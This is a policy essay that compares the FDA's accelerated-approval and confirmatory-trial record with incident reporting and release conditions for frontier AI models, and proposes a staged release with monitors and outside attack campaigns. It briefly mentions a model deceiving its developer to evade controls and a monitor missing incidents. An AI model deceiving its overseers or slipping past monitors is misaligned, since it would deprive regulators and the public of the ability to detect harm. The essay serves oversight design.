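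| What the company must show | An effect on a surrogate reasonably likely to predict benefit | The product may be effective, and its likely benefits outweigh its risks | Benefits outweigh risks on incomplete data, and full data will probably follow |
| What it owes afterwards | A confirmatory study | Whatever conditions the FDA sets, such as reporting side effects | Specific studies with deadlines |
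| How permission ends | The FDA withdraws it, or the company agrees to stop | The emergency declaration ends, or the FDA revokes it | It lapses after a year unless regulators renew it |

An emergency authorisation can rest on strong evidence or on very little. The first Covid-19 vaccines received emergency authorisation in the United States and conditional authorisation in Europe, based on the same large randomised trials. The FDA also authorised hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 in March 2020, on much weaker evidence, and revoked the authorisation 11 weeks later, when better studies suggested the drug didn't work.

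Europe's yearly renewals can become routine, even though requiring companies to reapply looks like the best way to hold them to their promises of further evidence. Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, got conditional authorisation in 2014. Later trials failed to confirm its benefit, but the European Commission did not refuse to renew it until March 2025.

### What patients gained

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated how early access affected patients on Medicare, the US government's insurance for people aged 65 and over. It covered 90 cancer-drug uses that the FDA approved early between 2012 and 2020. It included patients who started treatment before the FDA converted the approval to a regular one or withdrew it, or before the end of 2020 if the FDA had done neither by then.

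| Status or evidence by November 2024 | Share of 90 uses | Share of 178,708 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 57% | 80% |
| Withdrawn | 18% | 17% |
| Still under accelerated approval | 26% | 3% |
| Trials found longer survival | 30% | 45% |
| Trials found no survival benefit | 33% | 48% |
| Effect on survival unknown | 37% | 7% |

Only 30% of the uses had a proven survival benefit, but 45% of the patients got a drug for one of those uses. The first figure is better for judging how well the FDA chose, and the second for judging what the policy did for people.

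Naci and colleagues estimated that these patients gained 76,164 years of life by the end of 2022, or about five months each on average. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain, while 41 of the 90 uses produced none and four seem to have shortened lives. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion.

Timing explains part of the unevenness. Among breast cancer drugs, uses with a survival benefit spent an average of 16.3 months under accelerated approval, compared with 36.4 months for those without one. An effective drug tends to be confirmed quickly and move to regular approval, while an ineffective one can stay under accelerated approval for years as more patients take it. The 31,245 breast cancer patients gained a total of 1,648 years of life, an average of less than three weeks each.

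These are estimates from a model because Medicare reports how many people received a drug but not for which use. Naci and colleagues estimated the split between uses from one large insurer's claims. When the claims couldn't separate two uses, they assumed the one with a survival benefit, which makes accelerated approval look better. They also assumed no gain where nobody had measured survival, which makes it look worse.

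### The defence of early access

Supporters of accelerated approval have a larger estimate because theirs covers more patients and more years. *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs*, an article defending the programme, cites a model in which early access gave about 911,000 cancer patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life. Under different assumptions, the total ranges from 148,000 to 368,000 years. The article argues against judging the programme by the share of drugs that succeeded, because one excellent drug can outweigh many failures.

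That objection is right, but the two models' estimates are closer than the debate over them suggests. The larger estimate works out to about three and a half months per patient, compared with five in the Medicare study. Johnson & Johnson's *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology* promotes the larger figure, and the company sells several drugs that the FDA approved this way. But the conclusion that early access saved many years of life doesn't depend on that figure.

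How much time accelerated approval saves depends on how long regular approval would have taken without it. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, Merck says accelerated approval made its cancer drug Keytruda available about three years sooner. But the FDA first granted the drug accelerated approval, for melanoma, in September 2014 and regular approval only 15 months later. Merck's figure can be right only if the later trial would have taken longer without the early approval.

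The defence also doesn't show that the FDA had to accept every weak approval to get the good ones. Tibau and colleagues scored each drug's early results on a standard European scale of clinical benefit, and drugs with low scores had 4.6 times the odds of withdrawal (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 14.3). A stricter FDA could therefore have avoided some failures. But it would also have refused some approvals that it later converted, because in a companion study 62 of the 101 converted approvals had started with low scores.

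### Late studies, and studies of another surrogate

By 2022, 104 drugs with accelerated approval had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of those trials had passed their original completion dates, according to inspector general figures that Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite. Four were more than five years late. The 35 late trials represented about 13% of the 278 accelerated approvals granted by the end of 2021, so most companies were not behind schedule at that time, and the harm was concentrated among the minority that were.

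A drug given early approval can take many years to earn regular approval. The FDA approved Clolar, a drug for childhood leukaemia, in December 2004, when no study had shown that it prolonged lives, and the manufacturer agreed to do a definitive one. Michigan Public (2022) described a boy named Michael who took the drug and died in 2014, a few weeks after his 16th birthday. His mother thought its side effects might have hastened his death. FDA's *Verified Clinical Benefit* dates Clolar's regular approval to July 2022, more than 17 years after the early one. It also lists Imbruvica, another leukaemia drug, which went from early to regular approval in under six months.

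Required studies also run late outside accelerated approval. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases that the FDA approved in 2021 on condition that the company study its safety. By the autumn of 2025, the study had enrolled 21 of a planned 300 patients. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably linked to the drug. Liver damage was one of the risks the study was supposed to measure.

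A confirmatory trial can also finish on time without showing whether a drug helps patients live longer or better. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* followed approvals from 2013 to 2017 and found that 29 of 48 conversions to regular approval relied on surrogates again. Among the 46 approvals with more than five years of follow-up, in 19 cases the drug had not improved survival or quality of life in confirmatory trials, and in another seven the results were not yet available. Naci and colleagues found a similar share of conversions based on surrogates in their sample, 26 of 51.

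A second surrogate can strengthen the evidence, since a randomised trial that measures how long a cancer takes to grow is better evidence than a small, uncontrolled study of tumour shrinkage. Survival can also be hard to compare, because control patients often switch to the new drug once their cancer progresses, which narrows the difference between the groups. For a slow disease, measuring survival might take a decade. These are reasons to grant an extension, but the FDA has usually granted full approval instead. Edward Cliff, senior author on the study of 2013 to 2017 approvals, pointed out in an American Association for Cancer Research report that the agency gives up much of its leverage when it grants full approval.

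### Makena

Doctors gave Makena, a hormone injection, to women who had already had a premature baby, to try to prevent another. The FDA approved it in February 2011 based on one trial, published in 2003, in which 36% of women on the drug and 55% of those on placebo gave birth before 37 weeks. The trial used early birth as a surrogate for the baby's survival and health. Its planners had expected a rate of about 37% without the drug, so much of the difference may have been due to an unusually high rate in the placebo group by chance.

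FDA reviewers had doubts from the start. HHS OIG describes three rounds of review, during which the FDA's statistician objected that there was no second trial. The statistician eventually agreed to approval because the company would run one afterwards.

That trial had begun enrolling in 2009 but didn't finish until 2018. Once American women could get the drug from their doctors, few wanted to risk a placebo, and the company recruited more than half of the participants in Russia and Ukraine. The drug failed on the surrogate outcome, birth before 35 weeks, which occurred in 11.0% of women on the drug and 11.5% of those on placebo, among about 1,700 women. It also failed to improve the babies' health, which was the outcome that mattered.

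In October 2019 an advisory committee voted 9 to 7 for withdrawing Makena. The FDA announced in 2020 that it intended to withdraw the drug, and the company asked for a hearing, which took place in 2022. A second committee voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. The FDA withdrew Makena in April 2023, 12 years after approving it.

The company reasonably argued that the women in the second trial were at much lower risk than typical American patients, so the drug might still help those at high risk. But the trial had moved abroad largely because the drug was already on sale in the United States. Early approval had therefore helped create the doubt that kept the drug on the market.

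The trial took up about eight of the 12 years and the argument over its result only four, though critics of the case usually focus on the slow withdrawal. A rule requiring the trial to start before approval would not have prevented the delay, because the trial had already started by then. Nobody had required the company to recruit at a set pace.

### What Congress changed in 2022

Congress rewrote the terms in December 2022, after the approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab had caused a scandal.

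The FDA can now require a confirmatory study to be under way before it grants approval. It sets the study's conditions, which may include enrolment targets, a protocol and dates for each stage. Companies must report progress every 180 days instead of every year, and failing to pursue the study diligently is now illegal. To withdraw an approval, the FDA must offer the company a meeting and a written appeal and invite public comment, but it no longer has to hold the kind of hearing that delayed the Makena decision.

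The FDA's draft guidance says that for a trial to count as "under way", the company should have begun enrolling patients, set a realistic completion date and shown enough progress to meet it. The FDA can make exceptions. In September 2025 it approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 known patients in the United States, although the drug's maker was not due to start enrolling until early 2026. Most of the FDA's new powers are optional, as a legal expert stressed in a radio report carried by KMUW (2023).

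The best evidence for requiring confirmatory trials to start early comes from *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), which covers 102 cancer approvals that the FDA later converted to full approval. Conversion took a median of 2.78 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.59 years when it wasn't. The other study by Tibau and colleagues found a similar gap for failures, with withdrawal after 3.81 years when the trial was already running and 7.31 years when it wasn't.

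Confounding probably explains some of this gap, because companies are likely to start early when they have money and expect a good result. The studies also left out 34 approvals that were still unresolved in August 2024, so the true waits are longer. Even so, an early start should help, because patients join trials more readily when they can't get the drug any other way.

Companies have formally contested only three withdrawals, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues. Under the old rules, the breast cancer use of Avastin took 11 months from the FDA's proposal to the final decision, and Makena took 30. Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, was the first case under the new, faster procedure and the only one of the three. It took seven months. Avastin took only four months longer, so the new procedure may matter less than the FDA's willingness to use it.

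### The inspector general's review

The reform dealt mostly with what happens after approval. In January 2025 HHS OIG reported on the approvals themselves, after reviewing the FDA's files on 24 of the 278 drugs approved by this route up to 2021. It had serious concerns about three: Makena, aducanumab and eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The reviewers had picked ten of the 24 drugs because of complaints and only 14 at random, so these results can't be used to estimate how often the FDA goes wrong.

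Aducanumab's maker had run two identical trials of whether the drug slowed mental decline, and only one gave a positive result. FDA staff instead approved the drug in 2021 based on a surrogate, the amount of amyloid plaque in the brain. The agency never asked its advisory committee to vote on accelerated approval, and three members resigned. The company stopped selling the drug in 2024 and abandoned the confirmatory trial.

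Plaque had some value as a surrogate, since lecanemab, which also clears it, went on to slow decline in a confirmatory trial. The problem with aducanumab was the order of events. A surrogate is useful while the real outcome is unknown, but two aducanumab trials had already measured the outcome and disagreed. The FDA avoided that disagreement by relying on the surrogate.

Eteplirsen most sharply raises the question of what counts as "reasonably likely". The drug makes the body produce a shortened form of dystrophin, a muscle protein that patients lack. Key FDA staff thought a level of at least 10% of normal might predict a benefit, but patients in the trials produced less than 1%. The head of the FDA's drug centre approved it anyway in 2016, arguing partly that the company would otherwise run out of money for research. The confirmatory trial was due in 2021 but was still unfinished at the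 time of the inspector general's review.

By then the FDA had approved three similar drugs based on similar effects. One reviewer thought the evidence fell short but felt bound by the earlier decisions. Statisticians worry about the same gradual slippage when each new drug is compared with the last. In November 2025 the company published confirmatory results for two of its later drugs, and patients taking them climbed stairs no better than those on placebo. The company still plans to seek full approval.

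HHS OIG asked the FDA to define which applications must go to its internal council on accelerated approval, so that doubtful cases would get a second review. The FDA refused, and HHS OIG closed the recommendation as unimplemented in May 2026. The FDA did accept a recommendation to keep proper records of its meetings with companies.

### Withdrawals up to late 2026

FDA's *Withdrawn* lists 31 cancer uses that had lost accelerated approval by November 2024. Of these, 23 lost it after the start of 2021, including 14 in 2021 and 2022, before Congress passed the reform. The agency's cancer office began a campaign to review old approvals in 2021, and companies mostly agreed to withdraw when asked. Officials' decision to use their existing powers therefore contributed at least as much to the rise in withdrawals as the new law did.

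A withdrawal can happen without anyone learning whether the drug worked. Nine of the 31 withdrawals happened because confirmatory data were lacking, according to Tibau and colleagues.

One of the latest cases went more smoothly. The FDA had approved Zepzelca for small cell lung cancer in June 2020 because it shrank tumours. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that in the confirmatory trial, which randomised 724 people, median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months on ordinary chemotherapy. The company announced the result on 12 June 2026, and the FDA withdrew its approval for that use on 30 September. The drug is still approved for another use, which probably made it easier for the company to give up this one.

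Patients had still used the drug for six years without knowing that it was no better than the older treatment. The FDA gave Imdelltra early approval for much the same patients in May 2024, and its benefit was confirmed within 18 months. In September 2026, Merck and Daiichi Sankyo dropped their application for a newer drug for the disease after the FDA indicated that their data would not support accelerated approval (Fidler, 2026, *Merck, Daiichi end plans to seek speedy approval of lung cancer ADC*).

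Failed trials don't always lead to withdrawal. Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial. Treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale, and untreated boys by 1.9. Although the trial was the agreed test, the FDA gave the drug full approval and extended its use to boys who could no longer walk. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency demanded a halt to shipments, then partly reversed itself. Families had pressed hard for the drug at each stage, and it would be wrong to dismiss them.

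### Treatments for a handful of patients

Some new treatments may never have a confirmatory trial, because a laboratory designs each one for a single patient's mutation. In a November 2025 journal article, FDA officials proposed a way to judge such treatments, and draft guidance followed in February 2026, according to Ropes & Gray's *Rare Disease in Focus at FDA* (2026). The FDA calls this approach the plausible mechanism framework.

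Under FDA's draft *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), the evidence would include a well-understood genetic cause, proof that the treatment reached its target, and a comparison with the normal course of the disease, as AGG's *New Frontier* explains. The draft creates no new approval route, although people sometimes call it one, and it leaves the legal standard unchanged, according to the law firm McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies*. In June 2026 it was still marked as a draft, not for implementation. Nobody yet knows whether the framework produces reliable decisions, so it is a poor precedent for anything else.

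### Which conditions produced evidence

The weakest condition was a bare promise to do a study later. It relied on the company to pay for a trial that could only confirm that a product it was already selling worked, or end its sales. With Clolar and eteplirsen, little happened when nobody pressed the companies to move quickly.

Starting the confirmatory study before approval worked better than starting it afterwards, though Makena's trial shows that the study also needs a recruitment deadline. Enrolment targets address that weakness directly, but they are too new to have a track record. Progress reports help officials and journalists notice a late study, but don't help recruit patients.

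The choice of outcome mattered as much as the timing. When the FDA accepted a second surrogate as confirmation, it ended the company's obligation without finding out whether patients lived longer or felt better. A regulator who wants to find that out has to name, at the time of approval, the outcome to be measured and the result that would count as failure. The Elevidys case suggests that a regulator under enough pressure may not enforce even terms set in advance.

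Withdrawal worked when the company agreed to it but was slow when the company fought it. Under the American system, the drug stays on sale during the dispute, so the company benefits from delay. In Europe, the permission expires each year unless it is renewed, which in principle makes delay work against the company, but the Translarna case shows that regulators still have to be willing to let a permission lapse.

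Doctors cut their use of several cancer drugs soon after negative trials, according to *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025). A required study can therefore protect people even when the regulator enforces the requirement badly, provided that the study finishes and the public sees the result.

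## Writing the obligations that follow an AI release

A drug company that wins early approval must still give the regulator a specific study, even if the study is late. AI developers rarely have such a specific obligation. The laws that apply after a release mostly require them to report serious harm once it has happened, so a regulator worried about harm to a water utility has no required study or deadline to rely on.

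### Reporting duties in December 2026

The main duties come from the European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice, and from two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The table compares their rules on incidents. It mostly follows ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) for Europe, the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) for California, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* for New York.

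| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers of frontier models |
| What they report | Deaths, other serious harm, serious security breaches and disruption of critical infrastructure | "Critical safety incidents", which the law defines narrowly | Critical safety incidents |
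| To whom | The EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state |
| How fast | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

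In Europe, the AI Act creates the duty to report and sets the fines, while the Code of Practice sets the deadlines. Developers don't have to sign the Code and can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since August, the European Commission has had the power to demand information, examine models and order recalls. A separate rule, Article 73, covers high-risk AI systems, such as one that controls a city's water supply.

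California's law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The second is death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and the third is death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

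An attack on a water plant could easily fall outside this definition, because the law counts a hacking risk as catastrophic only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or evades control. The small group that worries the regulator would be directing the model themselves. Thieves could also copy a model's weights without creating a reportable incident, provided nobody was hurt. In Europe, the developer would have two days to report an attack that caused "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, in the words of act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. If engineers restarted the pumps the same afternoon, the developer might argue that the disruption wasn't irreversible and the deadline didn't apply.

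New York's deadline is shorter than California's, but accounts differ on when it starts. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), companies would have to report within 72 hours even if they only reasonably believed that an incident had occurred. In the governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. Under the memo's wording, a company could postpone its report by taking longer to decide whether one had occurred.

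### Reporting harm and looking for it

A duty to report incidents does not by itself require a company to look for them. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from "discovering" an incident, so a company that monitors badly will discover and report fewer incidents without missing a deadline. This is a practical concern, since METR reported in October 2026 that it had found gaps in one developer's internal monitoring.

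California indirectly requires large AI developers to look for critical safety incidents. They must publish a framework describing how they identify and respond to these incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't follow it. But each developer writes its own framework, so it largely decides how thoroughly it looks for incidents.

The European Code goes further, because signatories must monitor their models after release. According to act legal, an incident report should include any patterns in the monitoring data that may be connected to the incident, such as near misses. Developers can leave gaps in the first report if they record what is missing, which is reasonable when they have two days to write it. The general duty to monitor still leaves developers much freedom to choose which questions their monitoring can answer.

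It is also unclear what will happen after a company reports. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* makes this point about California and adds that the law doesn't require a company to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger to the public. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and its first anonymised annual summary is due on 1 January 2027. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but says California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

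### Restrictions in 2026 and what was to end them

Developers and the US government restricted several frontier models in 2026, and they were generally clearer about why a restriction began than about what would end it.

| Restriction | What was to end it | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, limited to selected partners from April | Safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs | Anthropic released the related Fable 5 to the public in June, with safeguards |
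| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, suspended on 12 June | No public test | The US government lifted the restriction on 30 June |
| General release of new frontier models, which Anthropic said in November it had paused | Better misuse classifiers | Anthropic had not announced an end |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model, delayed from November to January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress on safety and security | Still delayed |

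Anthropic gave only a limited set of partners access to Mythos Preview, through a defensive security programme called Project Glasswing, and attributed this decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes the company as saying that it would first try new safeguards on a less risky Opus model. That order was sensible, but in the quoted passage Anthropic doesn't state how often the safeguards could fail before it would consider them inadequate.

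Anthropic released Fable 5 less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Without a standard published beforehand, outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards had reached the company's original threshold or the threshold had changed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two separate decisions on 30 November. In an essay quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, he wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", which were not yet good enough for more capable models. The company also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Neither decision affects models already on sale, as Rojas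 (2026) notes of the training delay in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

The coverage of the pause gives no error rate that the classifiers must reach. Anthropic may have an internal figure and could have good reasons not to tell attackers exactly how well its filters work. But it could give the figure to the outside evaluators who, Johnson reports, now have "employee-like access" to its models, and let them announce when the classifiers meet it.

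Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days. A waiting period gives testers time, but if it ends on a fixed date, the developer can proceed even if the testers have learned nothing.

### The parts of a release condition

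A release condition should begin with a question that can be answered, such as "Do the model's agents damage customers' systems more than twice per million sessions?" The developer then knows what to count. "Monitor for misuse" poses no such question, so the developer can never finish meeting it. The condition also has to name a study that can answer the question. Usage logs are enough for counting accidents among vetted customers, but a question about attackers needs a different study.

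The study should start before the release. Accelerated approval's record suggests that confirmation comes sooner when the trial is already running at approval. An AI developer has another reason to start early, because it can't later recover sessions it never logged. Milestones should measure progress towards an answer, such as the number of sessions monitored or attack campaigns completed. Otherwise, a developer could complete a 30-day monitoring period in which hardly anyone used the model.

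The regulator and the developer should also agree in advance on the result that will trigger a restriction, because once a model is earning money, its developer can nearly always find a reason to discount incidents. The trigger can be a set number of incidents for fairly common failures, but a single severe failure should be enough.

Someone without a stake in the product should decide whether the trigger has been met and when to lift the restriction. Amodei has argued that releases that fail high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The condition should keep the restriction in place during any appeal, so that the developer gains nothing by prolonging the appeal.

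Finally, permission should expire, so that the developer bears the consequences of a late study. Renewal can become routine, as it sometimes has for drugs in Europe. Requiring the official who renews a permission to publish the results and the reasons would make routine renewal more embarrassing, though it might not prevent it.

### A specimen condition

The illustrative condition below applies these parts to the new model in the water-utility example. Its numbers show how the parts fit together and are not recommendations.

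| Part | Illustrative term |
|---|---|
| Open questions | (1) Do the model's agents seriously damage customers' systems without permission more than twice per million sessions? (2) Can people with modest skills get past its safeguards and use it to attack a water plant? |
| Studies | (1) A monitor screens every session, and independent reviewers confirm each incident. (2) Three fresh outside teams attack the safeguards each month, with the replica plant as their target. |
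| Start date | Both studies start 14 days before the first customer gets access. By then, the monitor must have caught at least 45 of 50 incidents planted in test accounts. |
| Users and monitoring period | 300 vetted companies for at least 30 days, then 3,000 for at least 30 days, then the public, with monitoring throughout |
| Milestones | Two million monitored sessions in stage one and 20 million in stage two. Access widens only when the developer reaches these numbers. |
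| Incident threshold | Ten confirmed incidents in stage one or 60 in stage two, one confirmed break-in at a real utility using the model, or one outside team reaching the replica's pumps |
| Response time | The developer tells the regulator within 24 hours and moves customers back to the previous model within 72 hours. After a real break-in, it has four hours to switch the new model off. |
| Who decides | The restriction starts automatically. A named official decides whether to lift it and publishes the reasons. It stays in place during an appeal. |
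| Expiry | Permission lapses 180 days after the first customer gets access unless the official renews it on the basis of published results. |

The threshold of ten is based on the number of incidents expected in stage one, which is about four at a rate of two per million sessions and about 20 at ten per million. The next table gives the chance of reaching the threshold if incidents are independent. The reviewers should count repeated incidents with the same cause at the same company only once, to make that assumption more realistic.

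| True rate per million sessions | Expected incidents in stage one | Chance of a restriction if the monitor finds every incident | If it finds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.8% | Under 0.01% |
| 5 | 10 | 54% | 3% |
| 10 | 20 | 99.5% | 54% |

With a perfect monitor, the threshold separates the best and worst of these models well. A monitor that finds half the incidents would let the worst model through almost half the time, so the condition tests the monitor first. A monitor that finds half of the planted incidents has practically no chance of catching 45 out of 50. Real incidents may be harder to spot than planted ones, so this test is a minimum. Reading a random sample of sessions instead would probably reveal nothing about what the monitor misses, because even at ten incidents per million, 10,000 sessions would contain 0.1 incidents on average.

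Stage two has ten times as many sessions as stage one, so it can reliably classify a model with five incidents per million, which stage one can't. In stage two, that model should produce about 100 incidents and would almost certainly exceed the threshold of 60. A model with two per million should produce about 40 and would rarely reach the threshold.

The second question is harder to answer. Three campaigns a month for six months would give 18 campaigns, and if all of them failed and they were independent, the result would rule out only success rates above about 15%. The main worry would therefore be reduced but not removed by the expiry date, and the official would have to judge the renewal on the whole safety case. The condition does at least ensure that new evidence about attackers keeps arriving.

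No American regulator can currently impose this condition on an unwilling developer, since participation in the framework under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, but a developer could agree to it. In Europe, the law firm BCLP notes that the Code gives staged access as an example of a safety measure, and signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model's risks before putting the model on the market. A developer could include the condition in that report without any change in the law.

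### Where withdrawal fails

These obligations assume that the developer can withdraw the model, which is impossible once it has published the weights. A recall order could make the developer and law-abiding companies stop offering the model, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from running a copy on their own computer. A developer who wants to publish weights should therefore finish both stages with a hosted version first, and the regulator should treat publication as a new release that requires stronger evidence.

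Restricting a hosted model also does less good once a similar one is available elsewhere. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February and held them back from general use until June. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October the company said the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The delay still gave Anthropic's partners several months to find and repair flaws. Such a restriction mainly provides time, so a condition should state what people are supposed to do with that time.

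Companies come to depend on a released system over time, which makes it harder to withdraw. The government's order forced Fable 5's shutdown after only three days of public use, so few companies can have built much around it, and Anthropic kept its other models available. After two years, a similar order might stop a hospital's scheduling or a bank's fraud checks. The regulator would know this and might hesitate to order a withdrawal even after long use had revealed a problem, which would weaken the threat of withdrawal.

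The specimen condition partly deals with dependence by sending customers back to the previous model. That works only if the developer keeps the old model running and customers occasionally test the switch. The old model must also be safe enough, which the regulator would have to confirm periodically as attackers improve. Contracts should warn customers that access is conditional, so that restricting it doesn't start a dispute over who pays.

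A developer may also release a successor before the study ends. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days after Fable 5. A 180-day condition attached to Fable 5 alone would have had more than half its term left when customers began moving to the newer model. The developer could then abandon the study because hardly anyone used the old version, and the unmet condition would not carry over to the successor.

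When a developer replaces a model, its obligations should pass to the replacement, including the unanswered questions, the unfinished studies and the expiry date. Restarting at stage one would be excessive for a minor update, which could instead enter at the stage its predecessor had reached if it did no worse in side-by-side tests and showed no important new capability. The two models' incident counts should not simply be added together, because a good record for one model could hide a bad record for the other.

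### Cost, privacy and small developers

Reviewing incidents would be cheap compared with training a frontier model. If the monitor flagged one session in 1,000 during stage one, reviewers would have 2,000 sessions to read. At half an hour each, the reading would take 1,000 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one person. The attack campaigns would cost more because they need skilled teams every month.

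The main drawback is delay. Two 30-day stages would have taken most of the 84 days between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and a developer that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Amodei said that holding back the Mythos-class models probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months. The public would also wait longer for the model's benefits. A 60-day delay is probably justified for a model with a large jump in dangerous capabilities, where a mistake would do serious harm, but not for every new version.

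Privacy should limit what monitors and reviewers see. Vetted companies can agree to let reviewers read flagged sessions, and can remove patients' or customers' names first. Members of the public are less likely to understand what they are agreeing to, so in the public stage an automated monitor could do nearly all the reading, and reviewers could see only the part of a conversation that it flagged. This would make some incidents harder to confirm, but the regulator should accept that instead of collecting everyone's conversations.

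Developers will probably be franker if their reports are confidential, and publishing a detailed account of a successful attack could help the next attacker. But so few companies build frontier models that even an anonymised summary may identify one of them, which gives officials a reason to keep it vague. Officials could publish the number of incidents and sessions, and whether each developer met its milestones, without describing any attack.

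To spare smaller companies, California reserves its penalties and heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. Although revenue is a reasonable measure of what a company can afford, it doesn't reliably indicate how capable the company's model is.

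As written, the specimen condition would be unworkable for a small developer. A company whose customers run 100,000 sessions a month would need 20 months to reach the first milestone. The regulator could waive that milestone and cap the number of users instead, because having few users limits accidents. The regulator should still require the attack campaigns, since one skilled customer could do as much damage with a small company's model as with a large company's. If the company can't afford the outside teams, the regulator could pay for them from a fee on the largest developers.
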